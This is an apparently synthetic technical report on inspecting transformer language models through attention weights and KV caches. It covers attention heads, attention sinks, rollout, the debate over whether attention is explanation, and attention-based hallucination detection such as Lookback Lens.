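# Inspecting language models through attention patterns and cached keys and values

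## How attention works and what a model caches

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Its central operation is attention, in which the model computes weights at each token over the tokens up to that point and combines information from them in those proportions. To avoid repeating work, the model also stores vectors called keys and values for every token it has processed in the KV cache.

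Researchers can inspect both the attention weights, which show which tokens a computation drew on, and the cache, which holds what later tokens can still obtain from earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues printed attention maps in their appendix. They remarked that many parts of the network appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, and considered this a possible side benefit of the design. Researchers have argued ever since about how much such maps reveal. That argument depends on details of the mechanism, so this report explains the mechanism first.

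### One token through one layer

Suppose the text is "Two old dogs" and each word is one token. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. These vectors had 512 dimensions in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. Every layer then reads from each token's vector and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They also believe that part of the residual stream at one token is often reserved for information about other tokens, so the vector at "dogs" may also hold information about "old".

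A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Current models rescale each token's vector before each part, a step called layer normalisation, which the formulas below leave out. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original model). Each head has its own three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, learned in training. Multiplying a token's vector x by them gives a query q, a key k and a value v. All three are linear projections of x, with 64 numbers each in the original model. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description, which is useful as a mnemonic: the query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers, and the value for the content it contributes.

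For the token at position i, the head compares the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each token j up to and including i:

score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs from 1 to i

result: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here dₖ is the length of a key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues write all three lines for all tokens together as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. A mask keeps each token from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Papers use these names inconsistently. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls aᵢⱼ an attention score. Below, "score" always means the number before the softmax and "weight" the number after it.

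Suppose the query at "dogs" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Two", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "old" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "dogs". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's result at "dogs" is roughly (0.755, 0.335), with most of it coming from "Two". Adding 10 to every score would give 12, 11 and 10, but the weights would stay the same. A weight therefore measures how well a token matches the query relative to the other tokens in the text, not in absolute terms.

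Dividing by √dₖ changes the weights a good deal. Without it, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0 and the weights 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so long vectors tend to produce large scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients are too small for training to work well.

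The head then multiplies its result by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream, and adds it to the vector at "dogs". All heads in the layer do the same. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

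Attention is the only step where tokens affect one another, as Laus and colleagues note. The word "Two" can therefore affect the prediction after "dogs" only through attention heads. The effect may be indirect. One head may copy information from "Two" to "old" in an early layer, and another may copy it from "old" to "dogs" in a later one.

### Two circuits in each head

The usual formulas run together two things that are easier to study apart. Elhage and colleagues rewrote them without queries, keys or values. Substituting the projections into the score gives

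sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √dₖ

so that only the product W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ matters for where a head attends. What it adds to the residual stream at token i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

so that only the product W_OV = W_V W_O matters for what it copies from there. (This is the row-vector notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.) The two products are the QK circuit and the OV circuit of the head. Vaswani and colleagues had described the heads of a layer as stacking their results and passing them through one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same output as a plain sum, which is why one can treat each head as a separate contributor.

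The separation lets researchers run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the attention weights held at those values. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV circuits do all the remaining computation.

The separation between the QK and OV circuits also causes errors in models with a single attention layer. A head that attends from the current word back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". But the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, and the OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the candidate for the next word. No part of the head uses all three, so if it promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind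 frequently. They also found that in one such model 10 of 12 heads were largely copying heads, whose OV circuits raise the probability of the token the head attends to. They tested for copying by checking whether the eigenvalues of the matrix from input tokens to output logits are mostly positive, which they call strong evidence rather than proof.

These results come from toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. In a deeper model, the matrices W_QK and W_OV still exist, but the vectors they act on are harder to interpret. From the second layer on, x contains what earlier heads wrote, which can change the queries and keys a later head matches, as well as what it copies. A head in layer 20 that attends to "dogs" may be matching something an earlier layer wrote at that position.

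### What the cache holds

A model generates text in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding it produces one token at a time, and each new token passes through all the layers on its own. Suppose the next token after "Two old dogs" is "barked". To process "barked", an attention head at each layer needs only that token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all four tokens. The earlier queries are not used again, so the model stores keys and values and discards queries. The mask stops later tokens from influencing earlier ones at any layer, so recomputing the old keys and values would give the same numbers.

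The KV cache after t tokens is thus a pair of matrices for every head in every layer, one with t keys as its rows and one with t values. Each new token adds a row to each. Tarasov and colleagues give its size in bytes as

2 × L × B × T × H × d × b

for L layers, B texts processed together, T tokens per text, H key-value heads of d dimensions each, and b bytes per number. A model with 32 layers, 32 such heads of 128 dimensions, and 2 bytes per number would store 524,288 bytes for each token, or about 52 gigabytes for one text of 100,000 tokens. Growth is linear in the length of the text. Attention maps grow with its square: for the same text a single head's map has 10 billion entries, nearly half of them zeros from the mask. A decoding step needs only the last row of that map, one weight per token so far, which is much cheaper to record than the full map of a long prompt.

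The cache shows what each head made available to later tokens. It doesn't contain the attention weights or the residual stream, so working out how much of that information a later token used also requires that token's query.

### How newer designs change the cache

The formula above takes no account of word order, apart from the mask. Vaswani and colleagues encoded word order by adding a position vector to each embedding. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) states that the rotations for positions t and s combine into a single rotation for the difference t − s. Positions 105 and 103 therefore relate in the same way as positions 5 and 3. Anyone inspecting the QK circuit then has a family of matrices to examine, one per distance, instead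 of a single matrix. RoPE also affects the cache. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) explains that ordinary multi-head attention caches keys after rotation. The cached values are not rotated. Each cached key therefore combines information about the token with its position, and moving the key to another position requires undoing one rotation and applying another.

Most other changes aim to make the cache smaller. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own queries. With 8 key-value heads for its 32 query heads, the model in the example would need 131,072 bytes per token and about 13 gigabytes for the long text. In multi-query attention, all the heads of a layer share one key and one value per token. *Towards Economical Inference* reports that such sharing reduces performance. With sharing, a cached key also no longer belongs to any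 one head, and two heads that use the same keys can attend to quite different tokens because their queries differ.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, stores a compressed vector instead of separate keys and values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model multiplies a token's hidden vector h by a matrix that shrinks it to a short latent vector c. Two further matrices expand c into the keys and values for all heads. The cache holds only c and one small extra key that carries the position. The extra key is needed because rotary embedding applies a rotation that changes with every position, so it does not fold into a fixed expansion matrix. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) also notes this difficulty. DeepSeek claims performance comparable to standard multi-head attention. A researcher inspecting the cache can read c directly or first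 expand it into keys and values.

All these schemes still store something for every token. For most of a long text, the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead merge the entries of neighbouring tokens into one, and some layers attend only to a selection of the merged entries. The models also keep a short window of recent tokens at full detail. With a context of one million tokens, the larger model needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. These models also widen the residual stream into several parallel vectors per token, which each layer mixes before reading, so anyone inspecting them must choose what to count as the activation at a given token and layer.

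*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a September 2026 model in which the cache is also less closely tied to individual layers. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, and many layers reuse entries that an earlier layer produced. Each layer keeps its own queries and short-range window. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, which makes the model cheap to serve. But the model is awkward to inspect, because overwriting one shared entry affects every layer that reads it, and one axis of the long-range attention map represents blocks of text instead of individual words.

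The word "key" is also used for feed-forward layers, which causes confusion. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known reading of these layers as "key-value memories". A feed-forward layer computes a sum of the form Σᵤ g(x · wᵤ) zᵤ, where each wᵤ detects some pattern, g is a simple non-linear function, and zᵤ is the vector that the layer adds when the pattern is present. On this reading, the wᵤ are the keys and the zᵤ are the values. Both are weights fixed by training and are the same for every text, whereas the KV cache starts empty with each new text and holds keys and values computed only from that text. Research on what facts a model stores in its feed-forward layers is a different subject.

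### Probes, autoencoders and the logit lens

Three standard tools read a model's activations without looking at attention at all, and they serve as the usual points of comparison.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no property, it computes σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation and σ converts the result into a probability. The researcher fits the direction w and the offset b to labelled examples, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the property can be read from x along a single direction, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction. Because a text yields one vector per token, the researcher must also choose which token to probe or whether to average them all. An attention probe learns that choice from data using a trained query vector.

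A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which often has many times more directions than x has dimensions. In its basic form, an encoder computes f = ReLU(x W₁ + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction f W₂ + b₂. Training penalises both reconstruction error and many or large active entries in f. Researchers call a dictionary direction a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, and they choose its name by looking at the passages that activate it. They can train SAEs on the residual stream or on the outputs of attention layers. An SAE probe is a classifier that takes f as its input instead of x.

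The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. It requires no training. There is some reason to expect these tokens to be meaningful, because Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each feed-forward layer, and an intermediate layer holds the part of that sum accumulated so far. But early layers may keep information in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, so a list of nonsense tokens is poor evidence that a layer holds no information.

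### Three ways to use attention for inspection

Attention is relevant to inspecting language models in three ways. All three involve keys and weights of some sort, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

One way to inspect a model is to read its own attention. The researcher runs the model on a text and records the weights aᵢⱼ, or the scores they are computed from, which the model used to produce its output. Some methods then train a classifier on these numbers, for instance to flag unreliable answers, but the classifier's input is still a record of where the heads attended.

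A researcher can study the cached keys and values by comparing them across texts, copying some from one text into another to see whether the output changes accordingly, or training a separate model to read the cache without changing it. A cached value contains information that later tokens could have used at that layer, though no head may have attended to much of it.

Attention probes add a new attention layer, trained on top of the model's activations. This layer has its own query, which is not part of the model, and produces its own weights. A plot of these weights over the words of a text looks just like an attention map, but it shows which tokens the probe relies on to predict its label. A probe for insults may put nearly all its weight on a token that gets little weight from any head in the model.

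## What attention maps show and what they leave out

The attention map of one head on one text is a square table. Row i holds the weights the head computed at token i, so every row sums to one. The mask leaves zeros above the diagonal. For "Two old dogs", the bottom row would be 0.665, 0.245, 0.090. A row shows which tokens a given token attended to, and a column shows which later tokens attended to it.

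Large models produce too many maps to read. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count 126 layers with 128 heads each in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which makes 16,128 maps for a single text. Looking at heads one at a time works when a pattern is striking, but it tempts people to pick texts that fit. Averaging one head's maps over many texts removes the quirks of individual texts, but the same position holds different words in different texts, so the average mostly shows patterns tied to position. Averaging over the heads of a layer gives a single map but loses more information. If one head of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01, the average is 0.04, which hides the one head that attended strongly to the token.

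The other approach is to specify a pattern in advance and score every head by how closely its attention map matches that pattern. Researchers identified most of the named types of head this way.

### Heads with a recognisable pattern

A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. Its score is the average of aᵢⱼ with j = i − 1. The head matters mainly because a later head can use its output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the pair as a circuit, which can act when, for example, a text contains "Captain Flint" and, some pages later, "Captain" again.

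1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Flint" attends to "Captain" and writes into the residual stream at "Flint" that "Captain" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the query at the second "Captain" matches keys that carry the information "preceded by Captain". The highest score therefore falls on "Flint".
3. The OV circuit of this second head copies "Flint" and raises its logit as the next token.

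The second head is an induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats, where word pairs learned in training are no help. It must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). For n random tokens repeated once, the induction score, or prefix-matching score, is

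(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ with j = i − n + 1, where i runs from n + 1 to 2n

A head that always put its full weight on the right token would score 1. A head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.014 on a sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same 50 again. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and a few score as high as 0.98.

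The prefix-matching score covers only the QK half of the definition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) therefore adds a copying score, based on the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used. A moderate induction score alone is weak evidence that training built a copying circuit. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fed previous-token information from a partly trained model into a randomly initialised one. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though the later heads were untrained. The score can also miss relatives of the induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words or concepts and tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token word. A score on random tokens is also little guide to what else a head does. Users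 of HeadVis, a tool for viewing heads across broad data, found that heads can behave quite differently on that data.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in prediction error as a text goes on. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that in-context learning improves sharply in the same early phase in which induction heads appear. Removing the heads at test time greatly reduces in-context learning in small models, but they acknowledge that their evidence for large models with feed-forward layers is mainly correlational.

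Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch a fact from a long text. They hid a sentence in unrelated material, asked a question about it, and recorded the attention maps as the model answered. A head counts as retrieving a token if, as the model writes it, the head's largest weight falls on that same token inside the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that the head retrieves, so a head that retrieves nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Over roughly 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, their chosen cut-off, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) leaves the cut-off as an adjustable setting, so the number of "retrieval heads" in a model depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

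Wu and colleagues also switched heads off. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model they tested below 50 on the hidden-sentence test, while masking random heads did much less damage. This is much better evidence than the maps because it shows that changing the model changes its answers. But it doesn't show that they found all the heads that matter. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score rewards only literal copying. A head that fetches a passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about may score zero.

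Recent work applies the same approach to reasoning traces, the long texts that some models write before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much attention each sentence receives, then computes the kurtosis of these amounts for each head. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far above the rest, and heads with high kurtosis are "receiver heads". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) defines a sentence's broadcasting score as the attention it receives through receiver heads from sentences several steps later. Many of the sentences that stand out in that work state or reconsider a plan without adding a fact or calculation.

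The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis generally favour the same sentences. But heads picked at random also agree with one another, with a correlation of 0.45, so some of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. *Thought Anchors* also compares a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with its base model and suggests that the reasoning model narrows its attention more, but this evidence comes from one pair of models. The broadcasting score is a quick way to find sentences worth testing, but finding out whether the later reasoning depends on them requires an intervention.

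### A weight is not a contribution

All of these scores count weights, and a weight is only one of the two factors in what a token contributes. Keep the weights of 0.665 for "Two" and 0.090 for "dogs", but suppose now that the value vector at "Two" has length 0.1 and the one at "dogs" has length 5. The weighted vectors have lengths

0.665 × 0.1 = 0.0665 for "Two"

0.090 × 5 = 0.45 for "dogs"

"Two" has more than seven times the weight of "dogs" but contributes less than a sixth as much. The attention map would be the same as before.

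*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures token j's contribution to a head's output at token i by the length ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, rather than by the attention weight aᵢⱼ alone. The head's output is the sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix W_O, including any bias term. The paper measures length after applying W_O because the resulting vector is what reaches the residual stream, and W_O can stretch some values and shrink others.

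Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to every other, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the separator contributes very little because its transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). They also found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, while the weights have almost no relation to frequency. BERT therefore discounts common words, but a heat map of the weights doesn't show it.

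The correction takes little compute and is worth making, but a vector's length doesn't capture its direction. Two contributions of length 0.45 that point in opposite directions cancel out. A long vector may also lie along a direction that no later layer uses, in which case it changes the residual stream without affecting the output.

### Attention sinks

Current language models attend heavily to the start of a text, as BERT does to the separator. A token that takes a large share of the attention despite having little meaning of its own is called an attention sink. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker that opens every text. Barbero and colleagues measure the sink rate, the proportion of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the rate is 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one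 with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. A randomly chosen map from such a model will most likely show one bright column on the left and very little else.

The softmax explains part of this. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a very short value vector is a harmless place for it. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head adds a good deal when it attends to the apostrophe but is idle, adding almost nothing, when its weight is on the marker.

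The mask gives a further reason for not reading such a column as movement of information. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, every later token can attend to the first one, but no other token can ever change the first one. If every text opens with the same marker, its keys and values are therefore identical for every text, at every layer. A head that attends to it fetches a constant. Only the amount can vary from one text to another, and the constant itself holds nothing about what the text says. (If the first token is an ordinary word, the head can of course learn which word it was.)

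*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the first token comes to receive high attention. The first attention layer gives this token a vector that a linear classifier can distinguish from all others, and a small set of neurons then makes that vector very long. The vector's length in the residual stream is associated with high attention. The token's value vector can still be short because it comes from a separate projection.

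It is less clear why training favours sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long contexts can mix information between tokens until their vectors become too similar, and that idle heads slow this mixing. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word, "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text with different context lengths. Sinks barely formed at 128 tokens and were much more common at longer lengths, although the models predicted text about equally well. These results fit their account but don't rule out others, such as the simpler explanation that heads need a way to switch off.

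They found that when a small model was trained with the marker always in first place, leaving it out at test time cut the sink rate from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Attention maps recorded without the marker may therefore come from a model that no longer works properly. In models trained without a fixed marker, the sink forms on whatever token comes first.

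Many people drop the first column of an attention map and rescale the rest so that each row sums to one again. This makes the map easier to look at but can mislead. A row with weights of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 becomes 0.75 and 0.25, so an idle head now seems to attend strongly to one token. Keeping the original weights, or multiplying them by the lengths of the value vectors, avoids this.

Sinks can also carry information. According to recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews sinks in models that take both images and text, the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. These models also form sinks on image patches, some of which carry over from the separate image encoder. The argument from the mask covers only the first token, because later tokens can gather information from those before them. Even a constant vector can affect the output, as a fixed bias would.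 A head's idle state may also be informative. When the models studied by Wu and colleagues invented an answer instead of giving the hidden sentence, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token.

### Tracing attention through several layers

Everything so far concerns one layer. In later layers, a weight on "old" applies to all the information the model has gathered at that position, which can include information from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens using only the attention weights.

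The simpler one is attention rollout. Let W be the attention map of a layer, averaged over its heads. Because the layer adds its result to a vector that is already there, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the step as V + WV = (W + I)V, where V holds the tokens' vectors and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each token keeping what it had. Halving this makes the rows sum to one again:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

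The rollout up to layer l is then the product of these matrices, with the latest layer first:

R(l) = A(l) A(l − 1) … A(1)

Each entry of R is a sum over all the paths from an input token to a token at layer l, and each path adds the product of the weights along it.

Suppose that "old" attends equally to "Two" and to itself, and that two layers have the same map. After one layer, the row of R for "dogs" is 0.333, 0.123, 0.545. After two it is 0.544, 0.159, 0.297. After ten such layers, the share for "Two" would be about 0.97. This happens because "Two" comes first. The first token can only attend to itself, so at every layer it keeps all of its own share and gains some from every other token. Abnar and Zuidema worked with a model without a mask, and they warn that rollout on a masked model favours early tokens unless one first corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to. Sinks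 add to the distortion because rollout multiplies attention weights, which are highest at sinks, where the contributions are often smallest.

Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's share is the largest amount that can flow between it and the later token without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that use the same pipe share its capacity, so their individual maximums cannot simply be added. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, which rules it out for long texts.

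To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with those from raw attention weights, rollout and flow. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, it was slightly negative for raw weights. They ran a similar comparison, using gradients instead of word replacement, on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too weak to be of much use.

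Rollout's assumptions make this unsurprising. It gives the residual connection and the attention result equal weight in every layer, whatever their actual sizes, and ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the differences between heads. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still uses the method, describes its result as propagation through attention, not as exactly what happens to a model's hidden states. Rollout also does not depend on the answer one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, and it applies equally to text. The rollout after "Two old dogs" is the same whether one asks why the model favoured "barked" or why it gave "slept" some probability.

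### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention maps dates from 2019 and mostly concerned a different kind of model. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector, called a hidden state, per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the prediction depends on that average. At the time, researchers commonly coloured the words by their weights and presented the result as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights did explain the prediction, two things should hold.

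If attention weights show how important each word is, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights in a recurrent network with gradients (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's input) and with the effect of leaving each word out. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement with gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. The other two measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the agreement was low because a recurrent network's hidden state at one word already contains information about its neighbours. *Is Sparse Attention more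 Interpretable?* (2021) later found that attention tracks the importance of the intermediate vectors better than that of the input words.

Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to change the prediction. They held the rest of the model fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and often saw little change in the output. They then searched for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output nearly the same, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights are highest on "waste" and the alternative ones are highest on "was", but both sets give a prediction of 0.01. Hospital records of diabetic patients were an exception. A few words in those records clearly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

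Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but disputed the second argument. They objected that attention weights can't be treated as separate from the model, because a trained part of the model computes them. Jain and Wallace had generated new weights for each text separately, without showing that any actual model would produce them. When the text is long and the only output is a yes or no, many weightings are bound to give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

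They then found that attention was almost unnecessary in some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so rearranging the weights on that dataset proves nothing. They also gave the recurrent model's weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore carry information about which words matter.

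Their last test was the fairest version of the original challenge. They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. On film reviews, the second model matched the first in accuracy with clearly different attention, but the simpler model scored only 0.700 when it used the second model's attention weights.

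The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention is far from arbitrary, and that a heat map can be a plausible account of a prediction. They also confirmed that two models can reach the same predictions with different attention, which is evidence against treating the map as a faithful account of how the model got there. This last finding may not extend far beyond simple classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train such pairs of models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

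Each of these classifiers had one attention layer, and its prediction had to pass through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries each token's own information past every head, and hundreds of heads work side by side, so no single map could explain a prediction in the sense that Jain and Wallace had in mind. Their objection that attention weights agree poorly with other measures of importance also applies to transformers. The last-layer weights in Abnar and Zuidema's transformer were a poor guide to which words mattered, and Kobayashi and colleagues found one reason why a large weight can mean little.

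Whether the complaint about alternative weights holds depends on the head. Masking a few dozen retrieval heads makes a model fail to retrieve a fact in its context, while masking as many random heads does far less harm. A method called attention knockout blocks only chosen tokens from attending to chosen others, so it tests a single entry in a map instead of a whole head.

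## Detecting hallucinations and injected instructions from attention maps

An attention map can be useful for detection even if it doesn't explain the model's answer, because a detector only needs numbers that differ, on average, between good and bad outputs. Researchers have used attention maps to detect claims that a model made up and instructions that an attacker planted in a document. They run the model on labelled examples, reduce each map to one or a few numbers, and then fit a simple classifier or set a threshold.

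The results below are given as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user can't tell from AUROC where to set the alarm threshold, or how many alarms will be false when bad examples are rare.

### Lookback Lens

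Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied contextual hallucinations, where the prompt contains the right facts but the model's summary or answer departs from them. They suspected that a model attends less to the prompt, and more to its own recent words, when it does this. For a prompt of N tokens followed by t − 1 generated tokens, they compute two averages for each head as the model produces the next token:

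C = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ, over the prompt tokens

G = (1/(t − 1)) Σⱼ aⱼ, over the generated tokens

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

The weights aⱼ come from the row of the map just before the new token, as *LEMON* (2026) states, because the query at that position produces that token. C and G are averages, so the ratio can be low even when most of the weight is on the prompt. If 100 prompt tokens share a weight of 0.8 and ten generated tokens share 0.2, then C is 0.008, G is 0.02 and the ratio is only 0.286. A head that spread its weight evenly would have a ratio of 0.5.

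The prompt also includes the first token, so weight on an attention sink there raises the ratio even though the head retrieves nothing from the source. *AggTruth* (2025) objects that the ratio also counts the system prompt and the question as context, which may make it less robust when prompts change. It still calls the method state of the art for checking short windows of text during generation.

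LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a passage and feed the averages to a logistic regression, which predicts whether the prompt supports the passage. They used the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. GPT-4o labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct and marked the unsupported phrases in the rest. Human checkers agreed with its labels on 97% of sampled summaries and 94% of sampled answers.

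They ran two kinds of test. In the easier one, every passage was entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the other, an eight-token window moved along the text and counted as unsupported if it overlapped any phrase marked as unsupported. The second test is closer to real use, where nobody has marked the phrases beforehand.

On the clean passages, the lookback detector did about as well as a classifier trained on hidden states (the residual stream vectors) from layer 28. When trained and tested on questions, the lookback detector scored 0.912 and the hidden-state classifier scored 0.914. On the moving windows, the hidden-state classifier was much better on the task it was trained on, scoring 0.973 on questions against the lookback detector's 0.871. But when these question-trained detectors were tested on summaries, the hidden-state classifier scored 0.577 and the lookback detector scored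 0.661.

Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. Oddly, though, the hidden-state classifier did better on windows than on clean passages. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if some were in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier that memorised wording would get an inflated score. The better of the two results, 0.661, is still weak for a detector. A separate text classifier, trained on 731,000 examples to judge whether one text follows from another, did no better on the windows (0.571 for summaries and 0.618 for questions).

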